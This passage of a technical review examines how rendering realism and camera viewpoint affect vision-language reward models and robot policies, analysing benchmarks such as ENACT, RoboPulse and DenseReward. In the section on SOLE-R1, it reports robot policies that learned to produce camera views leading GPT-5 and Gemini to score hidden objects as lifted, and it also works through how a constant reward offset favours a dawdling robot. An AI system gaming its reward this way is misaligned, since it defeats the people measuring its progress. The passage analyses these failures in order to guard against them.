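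The steps between these kinds of image probably differ in size. Adding texture to a bare curve can let a model recognise it as a mountain, while better lighting in an already detailed kitchen changes only the shading. The 2023 experiments, in which textures or realistic colours made failing training work, tested the earlier steps. Recent tests mostly start from pictures that already have textures and furniture.

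### Ordering what a robot sees

*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds its questions from BEHAVIOR, a simulator of household activities with near-photographic rendering. For each of 29 activities, a program goes through one recorded robot performance and picks out key frames where something changes, such as the fridge opening or the right gripper grasping a knife. Each question uses 3 to 10 of these frames, all from the robot's own viewpoint.

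In a forward question, the model receives the first image and an ordered list of changes, and must put the shuffled later images in order. In an inverse question, the model receives the images in order and must sort the list of changes. There are 8,972 questions. The main measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of steps the model gets right. A checking program accepts any order that fits the evidence.

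The study tested 30 models, all zero-shot. Questions with 3 key frames have two images to sort, so guessing gives the right order half the time, while those with 9 have eight images and 40,320 possible orders. On forward questions, GPT-5 mini's pairwise accuracy fell from 87.5% with 3 frames to 46.7% with 9, while people stayed at about 94%.

### Four levels of realism

For the rendering test, Wang and colleagues used 300 questions, with 50 forward and 50 inverse ones at each of three lengths (3, 6 and 9 frames). They kept the text and the correct answers, and changed only the pictures:

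| Version | How the team made it |
|---|---|
| Simplified ray tracing | Switched off reflections, ambient light and other lighting effects |
| Standard ray tracing (baseline) | Used the simulator's default effects |
| Path tracing | Used a slower method that simulates light more accurately |
| Photograph-like | Had the image generator GPT-image-1 redraw the frames in the style of photographs |

The test used GPT-5 mini and InternVL3.5-241B, an open model with 241 billion parameters. Neither model's accuracy changed significantly with any version. Every p-value was at least 0.2, so differences of this size would be common even if rendering had no effect. Making the robot white, skin-toned or a random colour in each frame also made no significant difference.

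The test could still have missed a modest effect. Suppose that scores on single questions have a standard deviation of about 0.35 (a rough guess) and that the team pooled the three lengths. Comparing 150 answers with 150 others then has a standard error of

$$0.35 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{150}} \approx 0.04,$$

so only differences of about 0.08 or more would count as significant. The camera results below fit this estimate, since a drop of 0.13 was significant and one of 0.06 was not. The team also treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both sets answer the same questions. Comparing them question by question would probably have revealed smaller effects.

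The photograph-like version also consists of generated images, not photographs. Wang and colleagues found that image generators often misdraw grippers and misinterpret what a robot is doing, so they wrote a long prompt instructing the generator to keep every object and pose in place. They also requested a gently blurred background, so this version may have gained realism but lost some useful detail.

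For real images, the team recorded videos in a kitchen, at a dinner table and at a workspace, and made 960 questions from them. Only InternVL3.5 answered these. Its pairwise accuracy, in percent, was:

| Key frames | Forward, simulated | Forward, real | Inverse, simulated | Inverse, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 88.3 |
| 6 | 45.9 | 49.0 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
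| 8 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 30.6 | 26.9 |

Wang and colleagues interpret these results as showing no significant gap between simulated and real images. However, the model's average score over all eight lengths was 3.5 points higher on real videos for forward questions and 4.8 points higher for inverse ones. The 18-point difference for inverse questions with 4 frames is too large to be due to chance if the 60 real questions are independent. The 2023 conjecture predicts a gap in this direction, but the real questions may be easier, because the two sets show different scenes and activities and people picked the key frames of the real videos by hand.

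### Changing the camera instead

With the standard rendering fixed, the team then varied the lens and the height of the camera. The baseline camera was 1.75 m above the floor, about the height of a person's eyes, and had an "aperture" setting of 40. A larger setting gives a wider view. GPT-5 mini's results were:

| Camera change | Effect on GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|
| Aperture 30 (narrower view) | No significant change |
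| Aperture 60, aperture 80 or fisheye lens | Significantly worse on forward and inverse questions (p ≤ 0.01) |
| 0.5 m higher | 0.13 lower on forward questions (significant), 0.06 lower on inverse ones (not significant) |
| 0.25 m lower | No significant change |

InternVL3.5's results were less often significant, but its accuracy changed by more than 0.05 in the settings that significantly hurt GPT-5 mini. In these tests, camera viewpoint mattered more than rendering realism.

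That ranking depends on how much ENACT varied each factor. A fisheye lens and a view twice as wide are large changes, while all four levels of realism started from the same detailed household scenes. Plain or stylised scenes, which ENACT does not include, might have hurt performance as much as the fisheye lens did.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models favour cameras that resemble human vision, but a simpler cause could explain part of the drop. If the focal length stays the same, an object's width in the image is inversely proportional to the aperture setting, so a mug 60 pixels wide at the baseline is 40 pixels wide at aperture 60 and 30 at aperture 80. All images were 512 by 512 pixels, so the wider views showed each object in less detail. Rendering the aperture-80 images at twice the resolution would separate the two explanations, provided the model can use the extra pixels.

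Missing visual evidence may also have contributed. The program that generated the questions checked that the changed objects were visible from the baseline camera, and the team reused them for the other cameras. An object visible from 1.75 m could therefore be out of view from 2.25 m. The team did not lower the camera by more than 0.25 m because the relevant objects would have been out of view.

### From ordering questions to reward scores

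ENACT's questions require models to recognise from an image that the fridge is open or that the knife is in the gripper. Every reward model needs this ability, though ENACT did not ask any model for a reward. If simplified lighting had made such things hard to see, accuracy should have dropped, so the result is evidence against lighting quality causing models to badly misread images.

ENACT provides much less evidence about the numbers a reward model would return because, like an ordering score, it can't detect when a rendering raises or lowers every score by the same amount.

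Long questions may also hide rendering effects. Wang and colleagues take the lack of a measured rendering effect as a sign that multi-step reasoning is the bottleneck. If so, the test is insensitive to differences in how well the models see. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model gets a step right only if it both reads the picture correctly and reasons correctly. If reasoning succeeds half the time and poor rendering lowers the success rate of reading the picture from 0.95 to 0.85, accuracy falls from 0.475 to 0.425, and the test could not detect a drop of 0.05. A reward model that only has to judge whether a cube is in a bowl needs little reasoning, so it would lose nearly the full 0.10.

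### Progress judgments on four kinds of video

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, come closer to a reward. Their benchmark, RoboPulse, shows a scorer two moments from the same recording and asks whether the later-presented one is further along in the task or further back. Guessing gives 0.50. The 1,800 pairs come from nine groups of 200, each with its own robot or data source:

- four groups of real robots (800 pairs)
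- three simulators, LIBERO, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 (600 pairs)
- recordings made with a hand-held gripper that a person moves around (200 pairs)
- first-person videos of human hands (200 pairs)

The team cut each demonstration into phases in which progress only rises, and assigned progress values by position in the recording. They also sorted the pairs by size of change relative to the progress still possible. Moving from 0.50 to 0.60 is a small change of 0.10/0.50 = 20%, while moving from 0.90 to 0.95 is a 50% change because only 0.10 was left. They measured backward steps relative to the progress already made.

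The accuracies by kind of video were:

| Scorer | Real robots | Simulators | Hand-held gripper | Human hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image against sentence (zero-shot) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| CLIP, image against image (zero-shot) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 (zero-shot) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (zero-shot) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (zero-shot) | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
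| Generative Value Learning (zero-shot) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| VLAC (trained) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Robo-Dopamine (trained), summary by domain | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Robo-Dopamine (trained), in the noise test | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Ji and colleagues group Generative Value Learning with the trained models, although it is a zero-shot method. The two Robo-Dopamine rows give different results for the same model on the same benchmark without added noise, and the paper does not explain the difference. The lower row agrees with the paper's headline accuracy of 0.83. The gap between simulators and real robots is about 0.15 in both rows.

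The table leaves out one trained model, Lee and colleagues' RoboReward, which scored between 0.15 and 0.22. A scorer that always ranked one image above the other would not do so much worse than guessing. RoboReward probably scored this low because it gives marks from 1 to 5, so both images often get the same mark, and a tie presumably counts as a wrong answer.

Every scorer in the table did better on simulators than on real robots, except the one that compares an image with a sentence, which did no better than guessing on either. The difference is clear for Gemini 3 Pro, at 0.09, or more than three standard errors. It is weak for GPT-5.2, at 0.03, or about one standard error. The gap also grows with the size of the change. For small changes, GPT-5.2 scored 0.46 on both kinds of video, and Gemini scored 0.55 on real robots and 0.62 on simulators. For large changes, Gemini scored 0.72 on real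 robots and 0.85 on simulators.

Ji and colleagues attribute the advantage to cleaner rendering and consistent lighting, whereas real recordings have clutter and sensor noise. They did not test this, and the simulated videos also differ from the real ones in their tasks, robots and camera positions. A difference in difficulty alone could produce the gap. For example, a scorer might get 80% of easy pairs and 55% of hard pairs right, regardless of how the images look. If 70% of the simulated pairs but only 30% of the real ones are easy, its accuracy will be 72.5% on simulated pairs and 62.5% on real ones, about the gap that Gemini showed.

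The individual datasets suggest that something like this is going on. These are the accuracies for large changes:

| Dataset | Kind | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | VLAC | Robo-Dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Real | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| AgiBot-World | Real | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| LIBERO | Simulated | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| RoboCasa | Simulated | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

VLAC was almost perfect on DROID's real videos and close to chance on RoboCasa's simulated ones. Robo-Dopamine, by contrast, did worse on real images than on simulated ones. On medium and large changes, most of this apparent weakness comes from DROID, where it scored 0.63. It scored at least 0.96 on every other real dataset. Ma and colleagues found poor camera angles and hidden objects in many of DROID's low-scoring clips. Differences in training data may explain the rest.

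### What the noise test shows

Ji and colleagues also blended each image with random noise:

$$\tilde{I} = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha\,\epsilon,$$

where $I$ is the image with pixel values from 0 to 1, $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.05 or 0.10. At $\alpha = 0.10$, Robo-Dopamine's accuracy on simulators fell from 0.89 to 0.84. The paper calls this setting relatively resilient and says the likely cause is clean rendering and simpler backgrounds.

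Robo-Dopamine is a trained reward model, and several people worked on both it and RoboPulse. The result therefore says nothing about zero-shot scorers. The full results also weaken the explanation:

| Videos | Robo-Dopamine, no noise | Robo-Dopamine, α = 0.10 | VLAC, no noise | VLAC, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simulators | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
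| Hand-held gripper | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Human hands | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Robo-Dopamine lost nearly the same amount on simulators (0.05) as on real robots (0.04). VLAC lost more on simulators than on any other kind of video. Clean rendering can't explain why performance holds up on simulated videos if it holds up just as well on real ones. The test also doesn't vary realism, because adding noise to a simulated image doesn't make it more or less simulated.

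### How this fits with the 2023 results

The newer findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the comparisons are very different. The failures in 2023 involved stylised and plain pictures, whereas ENACT uses detailed household scenes and the three simulators in RoboPulse show textured objects in furnished settings. Rendering realism could matter a lot between a diagram and a textured scene and very little beyond that. This would fit both sets of results, but nobody has tested one model across the whole range.

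The scorers also work differently. CLIP summarises a whole image in one embedding, so the rendering style affects the reward directly. A model that judges whether the fridge opened can in principle ignore the style and focus on the door. RoboPulse did include a CLIP scorer that compares images with sentences, the method used in 2023, but it was already at chance on real videos, so it couldn't show a further loss on simulated ones.

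The measures also differ. Rocamonde and colleagues needed a reward that rose steadily enough for an agent to learn from. RoboPulse compares two moments from the same recording, so it can't detect a constant offset that the rendering style adds to every score.

The evidence gives no reason to expect recent models to misjudge which of two states is further along in a task because the images come from a textured simulator. It is still unclear whether this is also true of plain renderings, which many robot-learning experiments still use. Neither benchmark includes a general-purpose model released in 2026.

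### The same trajectory, drawn several ways

A direct test would be to render one recorded trajectory at several levels of realism and score every version with the same reward model. A brief search turned up no published test of this kind.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests the effect of instruction wording, but its design would also suit a test of rendering realism. It keeps the robot video fixed, rewords the instruction, and asks models for a score from 1 to 5. It also repeats identical queries on 300 pairs of video and instruction, which shows how much the scores vary when the input stays the same. A rendering test would need the same check, because random variation could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of realism.

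ENACT's software already does the hard part, which is replaying stored trajectories and rendering them in several ways. A team would need to add a plain rendering, ask for a progress score instead of an ordering, and calculate true progress from the simulator's state. The trajectories should include failures.

Some invented scores show what the results could reveal:

| Rendering | Half-finished task | Finished task | Difference |
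|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Textured | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Path-traced | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The path-traced scores differ from the textured ones only in being 0.05 higher, but the plain version also halves the difference between the two states. Pairwise tests such as RoboPulse would count all three versions as correct.

Even the most realistic version in such a test would still be a rendering. To include a real photograph, a team would have to arrange real objects to match a stored state, and the effect of small placement errors on the reward would be hard to separate from the effect of the difference in appearance.

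## Carrying a reward from a simulator to a real robot

When a robot moves from a simulator to a real table, its policy may misread the real images and choose bad actions, or its reward model may misread them and score the actions wrongly. If the robot fumbles because the real table is shinier than the simulated one, that is a policy gap, even if the reward model correctly gives every failure a low score. If the reward model gives 0.9 to a cube lying beside the bowl instead of in it, that is a reward gap, and a robot that is still training will learn to leave cubes there. Differences in friction and contact also cause failures that better images would not fix.

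Moving from a simulator to a real robot often makes the images less like the policy's training data but more like the reward model's. A policy trained in a simulator has been trained only on rendered images, whereas a zero-shot reward comes from a model trained mostly on photographs. A trained reward model can be mismatched with either kind of image, depending on its training videos.

### Where the reward does its work

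Which gap matters depends on how a laboratory uses the reward:

| Use of the reward | Policy gap? | Reward gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the simulator, before the finished policy moves to the robot | Yes, if the policy acts on images | No, the model scores only rendered images |
| Only on the real robot | No, if the policy learns from real images | Only if the model learned from rendered images |
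| Tested in the simulator, then used for training on the real robot | Only if the policy also started in the simulator | Yes, because the test result may not hold for real images |

Using the reward only in the simulator avoids the reward gap, but a bad reward can still teach the policy the wrong behavior there. A policy that has learned to hover the gripper on the camera's line of sight will do the same on the real robot. In a simulator, a vision-language reward is mainly useful for tasks like kneeling, where a reward formula is hard to write.

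Training on the real robot removes the policy gap, but it takes robot time and provides no measure of true progress to check the reward's scores against. Testing the reward in a simulator first is therefore attractive, and some of the findings should carry over. For example, if a simulated cup hides the cube from a simulated camera, a real cup of the same size will hide it from a real camera in the same place. But errors caused by glare, motion blur or a patterned tablecloth may appear only on the real robot.

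### Three reward models and their cameras

Three trained reward models from 2026 have some evidence on real images. The model in *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) was trained entirely in simulation, while those in *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) and *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) were trained on both simulated and real videos. Schroeder's team calls SOLE-R1 "zero-shot", meaning that they did not tune it for the test tasks.

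| | Rewarding DINO | SOLE-R1 | DenseReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What learned | A small network on top of frozen image and text encoders | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters |
| Training images | Simulated only | Real and simulated | 89% of attempts simulated, 11% real |
| Cameras on the real robot | Gripper camera and one outside camera | Shoulder camera and wrist camera, in one picture | Outside and wrist cameras on the robot; the reward model's input is unspecified |
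| Policy trained with the reward on the real robot? | No | Yes, with no other reward | Yes, alongside a signal for task completion |

### Scores for real images

Krack and colleagues' training data came from 24 tasks in Meta-World+, a simulator of tabletop tasks, and from a simulated copy of a cube-picking task in their own laboratory. The model receives two images and the task sentence. During training, the team randomised the position of the gripper camera and drew the second view from several outside cameras. They trained the model on pairs of states. If the first state has the higher true reward and the model gives the two states scores $s_0$ and $s_1$, the loss is

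$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_0 - s_1)/\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss punishes a wrong order. The loss is small when the better state has the clearly higher score. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding a constant to both changes nothing.

On new simulated attempts, the model correctly ordered more than 80% of pairs of states whose true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 of the full range. Both states in a pair came from the same camera configuration, so the test could not detect a constant offset between cameras. The team reported the best configuration for each task, so a laboratory with a different one might do worse.

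To test the model on hardware, Krack and colleagues recorded expert attempts at picking up a cube with a Franka arm and plotted the predicted reward. They had no true rewards for these attempts, so they could only judge whether the curves looked sensible. The model scores each moment without being given earlier frames, so it can't produce a rising curve by counting them. A rising curve is therefore more informative here than it would be from a model that is given the whole video.

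But the real attempts were all by experts. In simulation, the model was much worse at ordering states from random attempts than from expert ones, and a robot learning from scratch begins with random attempts. A plot also can't show whether differences in scores still give accurate probabilities on real images. The team converts a difference in scores into a probability that one state is better, $p = \sigma((s_0 - s_1)/\tau)$, with $\tau$ refitted for this purpose. On simulated images, these probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average. If real images halved every difference in scores, the probability for a pair with a scaled difference of 2 would drop from 0.88 to 0.73, but the order would stay the same and the curve would still rise.

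Fang and colleagues did measure errors on real video. Their training set has 26,579 attempts, of which 2,986 come from DROID and the rest from three simulators. In one of these, Isaac Sim, they caused failures deliberately, for example by shifting the grasp target so that the gripper closed on air, or by twisting the hand so that the object fell on the way. These are the mean absolute errors on progress from 0 to 1:

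| Model | DROID (real) | Isaac Sim | RoboSuite | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B (zero-shot) | 0.532 | 0.285 | 0.195 | 0.478 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters (trained) | 0.484 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.431 |
| DenseReward (trained) | 0.259 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.044 |

DenseReward's headline error is 0.081, but that figure is mostly about simulated images. The published errors of the eight models in the comparison fit together only if about 9% of the test data came from DROID. With roughly 40% from Isaac Sim, 41% from RoboSuite and 10% from LIBERO, DenseReward's average is

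$$0.09 \times 0.259 + 0.40 \times 0.081 + 0.41 \times 0.051 + 0.10 \times 0.044 \approx 0.081.$$

The relevant figure for a laboratory that plans to use the model on a real robot is 0.259, which is more than three times as large.

It is less clear that realism causes this difference. Before training, Qwen3-VL-4B had nearly the same error on LIBERO's simulated images as on DROID's real ones. Training then cut the error by 91% on LIBERO and by 51% on DROID. DROID's scenes and cameras vary widely, which may make it harder to learn from a few thousand clips. Robo-Dopamine also did worst on DROID among the real datasets in the RoboPulse benchmark. Five of the seven other models had errors above 0.50 on DROID, which is worse than always answering 0.5, since no true value is more than 0.5 away from that. Either these models misread the clips completely or DROID's labels measure something other than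 the progress these models estimate.

### Learning on the robot

SOLE-R1 has had the most demanding test of the three, because its scores were the robot's only reward. It was trained on about 41,000 robot videos. For simulated videos, the team calculated progress from distances, much as in ROVER. For real videos, they assumed that progress rises evenly with time, and reversed some segments to create examples of lost progress. At each step, the model writes a short explanation of what has changed before giving a progress value between −100 and 100.

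Policies trained from random actions on 40 tasks, in four simulators and on a real Franka arm, reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks when SOLE-R1 supplied the reward, on 7 with GPT-5 and on 5 with Gemini. Robometer, RoboReward and the other models that score without written reasoning produced almost no successes outside a few Meta-World tasks.

The six real tasks included touching a strawberry among other objects, picking up a can, and opening and closing a drawer. The team stopped each SOLE-R1 run after two hours, or roughly 150 attempts at about 1,500 actions an hour and 20 actions per attempt. The policy saw the same two cameras as the reward model, at lower resolution. It learned on the robot it would later control, so it did not have to transfer from a simulator. Every attempt had the same length, so a constant added to the reward by the camera would have done no harm.

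These real-robot results are encouraging but limited. Each comes from one training run, and the team counted an attempt as a success if the robot met the condition at any moment, so briefly lifting the can was enough. They did not measure how accurate the scores were on real images compared with simulated ones, so the runs show only that the reward gap was small enough for some learning.

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini also involves different cameras. Those models received only the shoulder view because, on ten simple Meta-World tasks, they did best with the outside camera alone. When they received a picture that combined the shoulder and wrist views, they sometimes described several robots. The choice to leave out the wrist view on the real robot was therefore based on simulator tests. It may have been right, but a real wrist camera could be easier or harder to read than a simulated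 one.

Schroeder and colleagues then went through 100 attempts by hand, some simulated and some real, and sorted the failures by cause:

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Object's state unclear from the views | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Took a promising look, such as closeness, for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% |
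| Saw a success that did not happen | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

Each column is a share of that model's own failures, so the 29% doesn't mean that SOLE-R1 misjudged hidden objects more often than GPT-5. GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, and the policy learned to produce views that caused this error. SOLE-R1 usually gave a low score when the object's state was unclear. That protects against reward hacking, but a robot that gets no reward for its hidden successes may never learn the task. The wrist camera was a common cause of occlusion errors because the gripper blocked its view at the moment of contact.

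When the team left general-purpose data on spatial relations and on comparing several images out of training, the reward became more sensitive to camera viewpoint and scene textures, and could again treat a partly hidden object as grasped. The team based this on watching the attempts and didn't give separate figures for viewpoint and texture.

Fang's team used DenseReward more cautiously. They started from π0, a general-purpose robot policy that already worked some of the time, and kept its weights fixed. Training adjusted only the random noise from which π0 generates its actions. At each decision the reward was

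$$r_t = -1 + \hat{y}_t,$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is DenseReward's progress score, and the −1 disappeared at the last step if the robot had completed the task. Success at stacking cups rose from 60% without the progress score to 80% with it, and at putting a ball in a basket from 40% to 70%. The robot needed only about 20 practice attempts for the cups and 10 for the ball. With ten test trials for each figure, the combined gain is 25 percentage points with a standard error of about 15, so luck could account for much of it.

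This reward is almost the same as the one in the earlier example of a constant offset, in which a robot that finished in 20 steps lost out to one that stayed at 0.8 for 100 steps once the camera added more than 0.125 to every score. Dropping the −1 at the end is worth one extra point to the robot that finishes. The robot that dawdles then wins if the offset $b$ satisfies

$$-20 + 100b > -9 + 20b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad b > 0.1375.$$

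DenseReward's average error on real DROID clips is about twice that. Probably only part of this error is a constant offset. The real experiment evidently did not fail in this way, but a new camera position could cause it to. Rewarding the change in progress would be safer.

Krack and colleagues used that safer form, adding the change in predicted reward to a plain success signal, but only in simulation. They trained policies on eight tasks from the model's training set. The policies received the positions of the robot and the objects instead of images, so these runs could not test either gap. The team also points out that the guarantee that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged may not hold with real cameras. It requires a score that depends only on the state, but when something relevant is hidden, two different states can look identical and receive the same score. Their two cameras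 in Meta-World+ usually show the whole scene, which may not be possible in a real workshop.

### Realistic images and the policy

The rendering studies in this part are about policies that learned to imitate simulated demonstrations. None of the studies used a reward model to score images.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, trained a policy on five two-armed tasks with 100 simulated demonstrations each, then ran it on a real robot with one forward-facing camera. They compared three levels of rendering: no ray tracing, ray tracing, and ray tracing with more light rays and more bounces per ray. Success on the real robot rose with realism, but the step from the middle level to the highest added little. All four versions of ENACT used images at least as detailed as ray-traced household scenes, and vision-language models showed no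 clear change in performance between them. Both results fit the idea that realism helps only up to some level, although one is about policies and the other about answering questions.

Jin and colleagues also varied other things in the simulated demonstrations. Averaged over the five tasks, success on the real robot was:

| What varied between simulated demonstrations | Real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
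| Distracting objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Moving the camera or the table helped more than changing how the scene looked, though this depends on how far the team moved them. A policy also needs to know where things are more precisely than a reward model does. Still, the result supports Krack's decision to randomise the camera when training a reward model in simulation.

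The same experiment shows how unreliable a simulated test can be. After training with all five variations, the policy rang a bell in 54% of attempts in unfamiliar simulated scenes and 49.7% of attempts in real ones. When the task was to hit a block with a hammer, it succeeded in 49% of simulated attempts but only 11.5% of real ones. Based on the simulated results alone, one would have expected the two tasks to work about equally well. The larger drop on the hammer task may come more from contact and weight than from images.

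A second study found a much larger effect of realism. Huang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRender*, trained a video generator to redraw simulated recordings as realistic video. It follows the simulator's depth maps and the outline of the robot, so the movements stay the same while the textures, lighting and background change. They trained policies on three versions of the same simulated demonstrations and tested them on eight real tasks, ten attempts each:

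| Training video | Average real success |
|---|---|
| Raw simulator images | 10% |
| Simulator images with random textures and lighting | 20% |
| Redrawn by RoboRender | 71% |

Realism explains only part of this gain. For four pick-and-place tasks, the generator also added distracting objects to the training video, and the real test included such objects. When the test had no distracting objects, the three kinds of policy succeeded 48%, 70% and 80% of the time, so most of RoboRender's lead over random textures disappeared on these tasks.

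Variety also mattered. For opening a fridge and a drawer, the team trained policies on half of the simulated recordings. The policies never succeeded when each recording was redrawn as one video, but they succeeded 65% of the time when each was redrawn as two differently decorated videos. The images were equally realistic in both cases.

The raw images and the randomised ones both failed completely on three tasks: the fridge, the drawer, and picking out a green marker with an unfamiliar robot arm. Huang and colleagues generated the demonstrations for these three in MuJoCo, whose standard images are fairly plain, and those for the other five in OmniGibson, which has more detailed rendering. This fits the idea that the step away from plain images matters most, but the tasks differ in other ways too; for example, a handle the same colour as its door is hard to find in any image.

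These results are most relevant to reward models like Rewarding DINO, which, like the policies, learn from rendered images and are then used on real ones. A zero-shot model trained on photographs doesn't make that transfer, so RoboRender's 71% is weak evidence of how it would score a real kitchen.

### A check before deployment

A laboratory can look for a reward gap before it lets the robot train. Suppose it stops a real attempt at three moments and measures the true progress as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Three cameras film each moment, and the reward model scores every image. Camera A gives correct scores. Camera B adds 0.1 to everything. The arm blocks camera C at the end, so the last score stays at 0.5:

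| True progress | Camera A | Camera B | Camera C | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the three scores in a row. In the last row the scores differ from their average by 0.067, 0.167 and −0.233, so the spread is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.067^2 + 0.167^2 + 0.233^2}{3}} \approx 0.17.$$

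Averaged over all rows, the absolute error is 0.1 for both cameras B and C, which hides the difference between them. Camera B's error is the same everywhere, so subtracting 0.1 from its scores removes it. After that correction, the spread is 0 in the first two rows and 0.14 in the last, where all of it comes from camera C.

Camera C fails at the moment that decides whether the task succeeds. If the reward is the change in estimated progress, the final stage earns 0.3 from camera A and nothing from camera C. If the robot drops the cube beside the bowl, where true progress is 0.5, the estimate from camera C may well be 0.5 again, so success and failure would earn the same reward and a robot trained on camera C alone would have no incentive to finish.

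Measuring the spread requires no labels, only cameras that film at the same time. But if the arm blocked all three cameras in the last row and every view scored 0.5, the spread would be 0 even though no camera showed the outcome. So the laboratory also needs the true outcome for at least the final states, which a person can supply by looking at the scene. The test should include near misses, such as a cube on the rim of the bowl, as well as clean successes. The laboratory should also score some images twice to measure the model's random variation.

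The recordings should include attempts by the policy that will be trained, as well as by people steering the robot. A simulated copy of the table, with the cameras in the same places, can show in advance which views the arm will block. It is less likely to reveal an offset like camera B's, which may come from the light in the room or the colour of the wall.

During training, a person can occasionally judge a few attempts and compare those judgements with the scores. High scores for failed attempts point to a reward gap. If failed attempts score low, the reward model is detecting the failure, and the problem may be the policy, the physics, or scores too flat to learn from, where a half-finished task scores nearly the same as a barely started one. If the scores are too flat, another camera may help more than further training.
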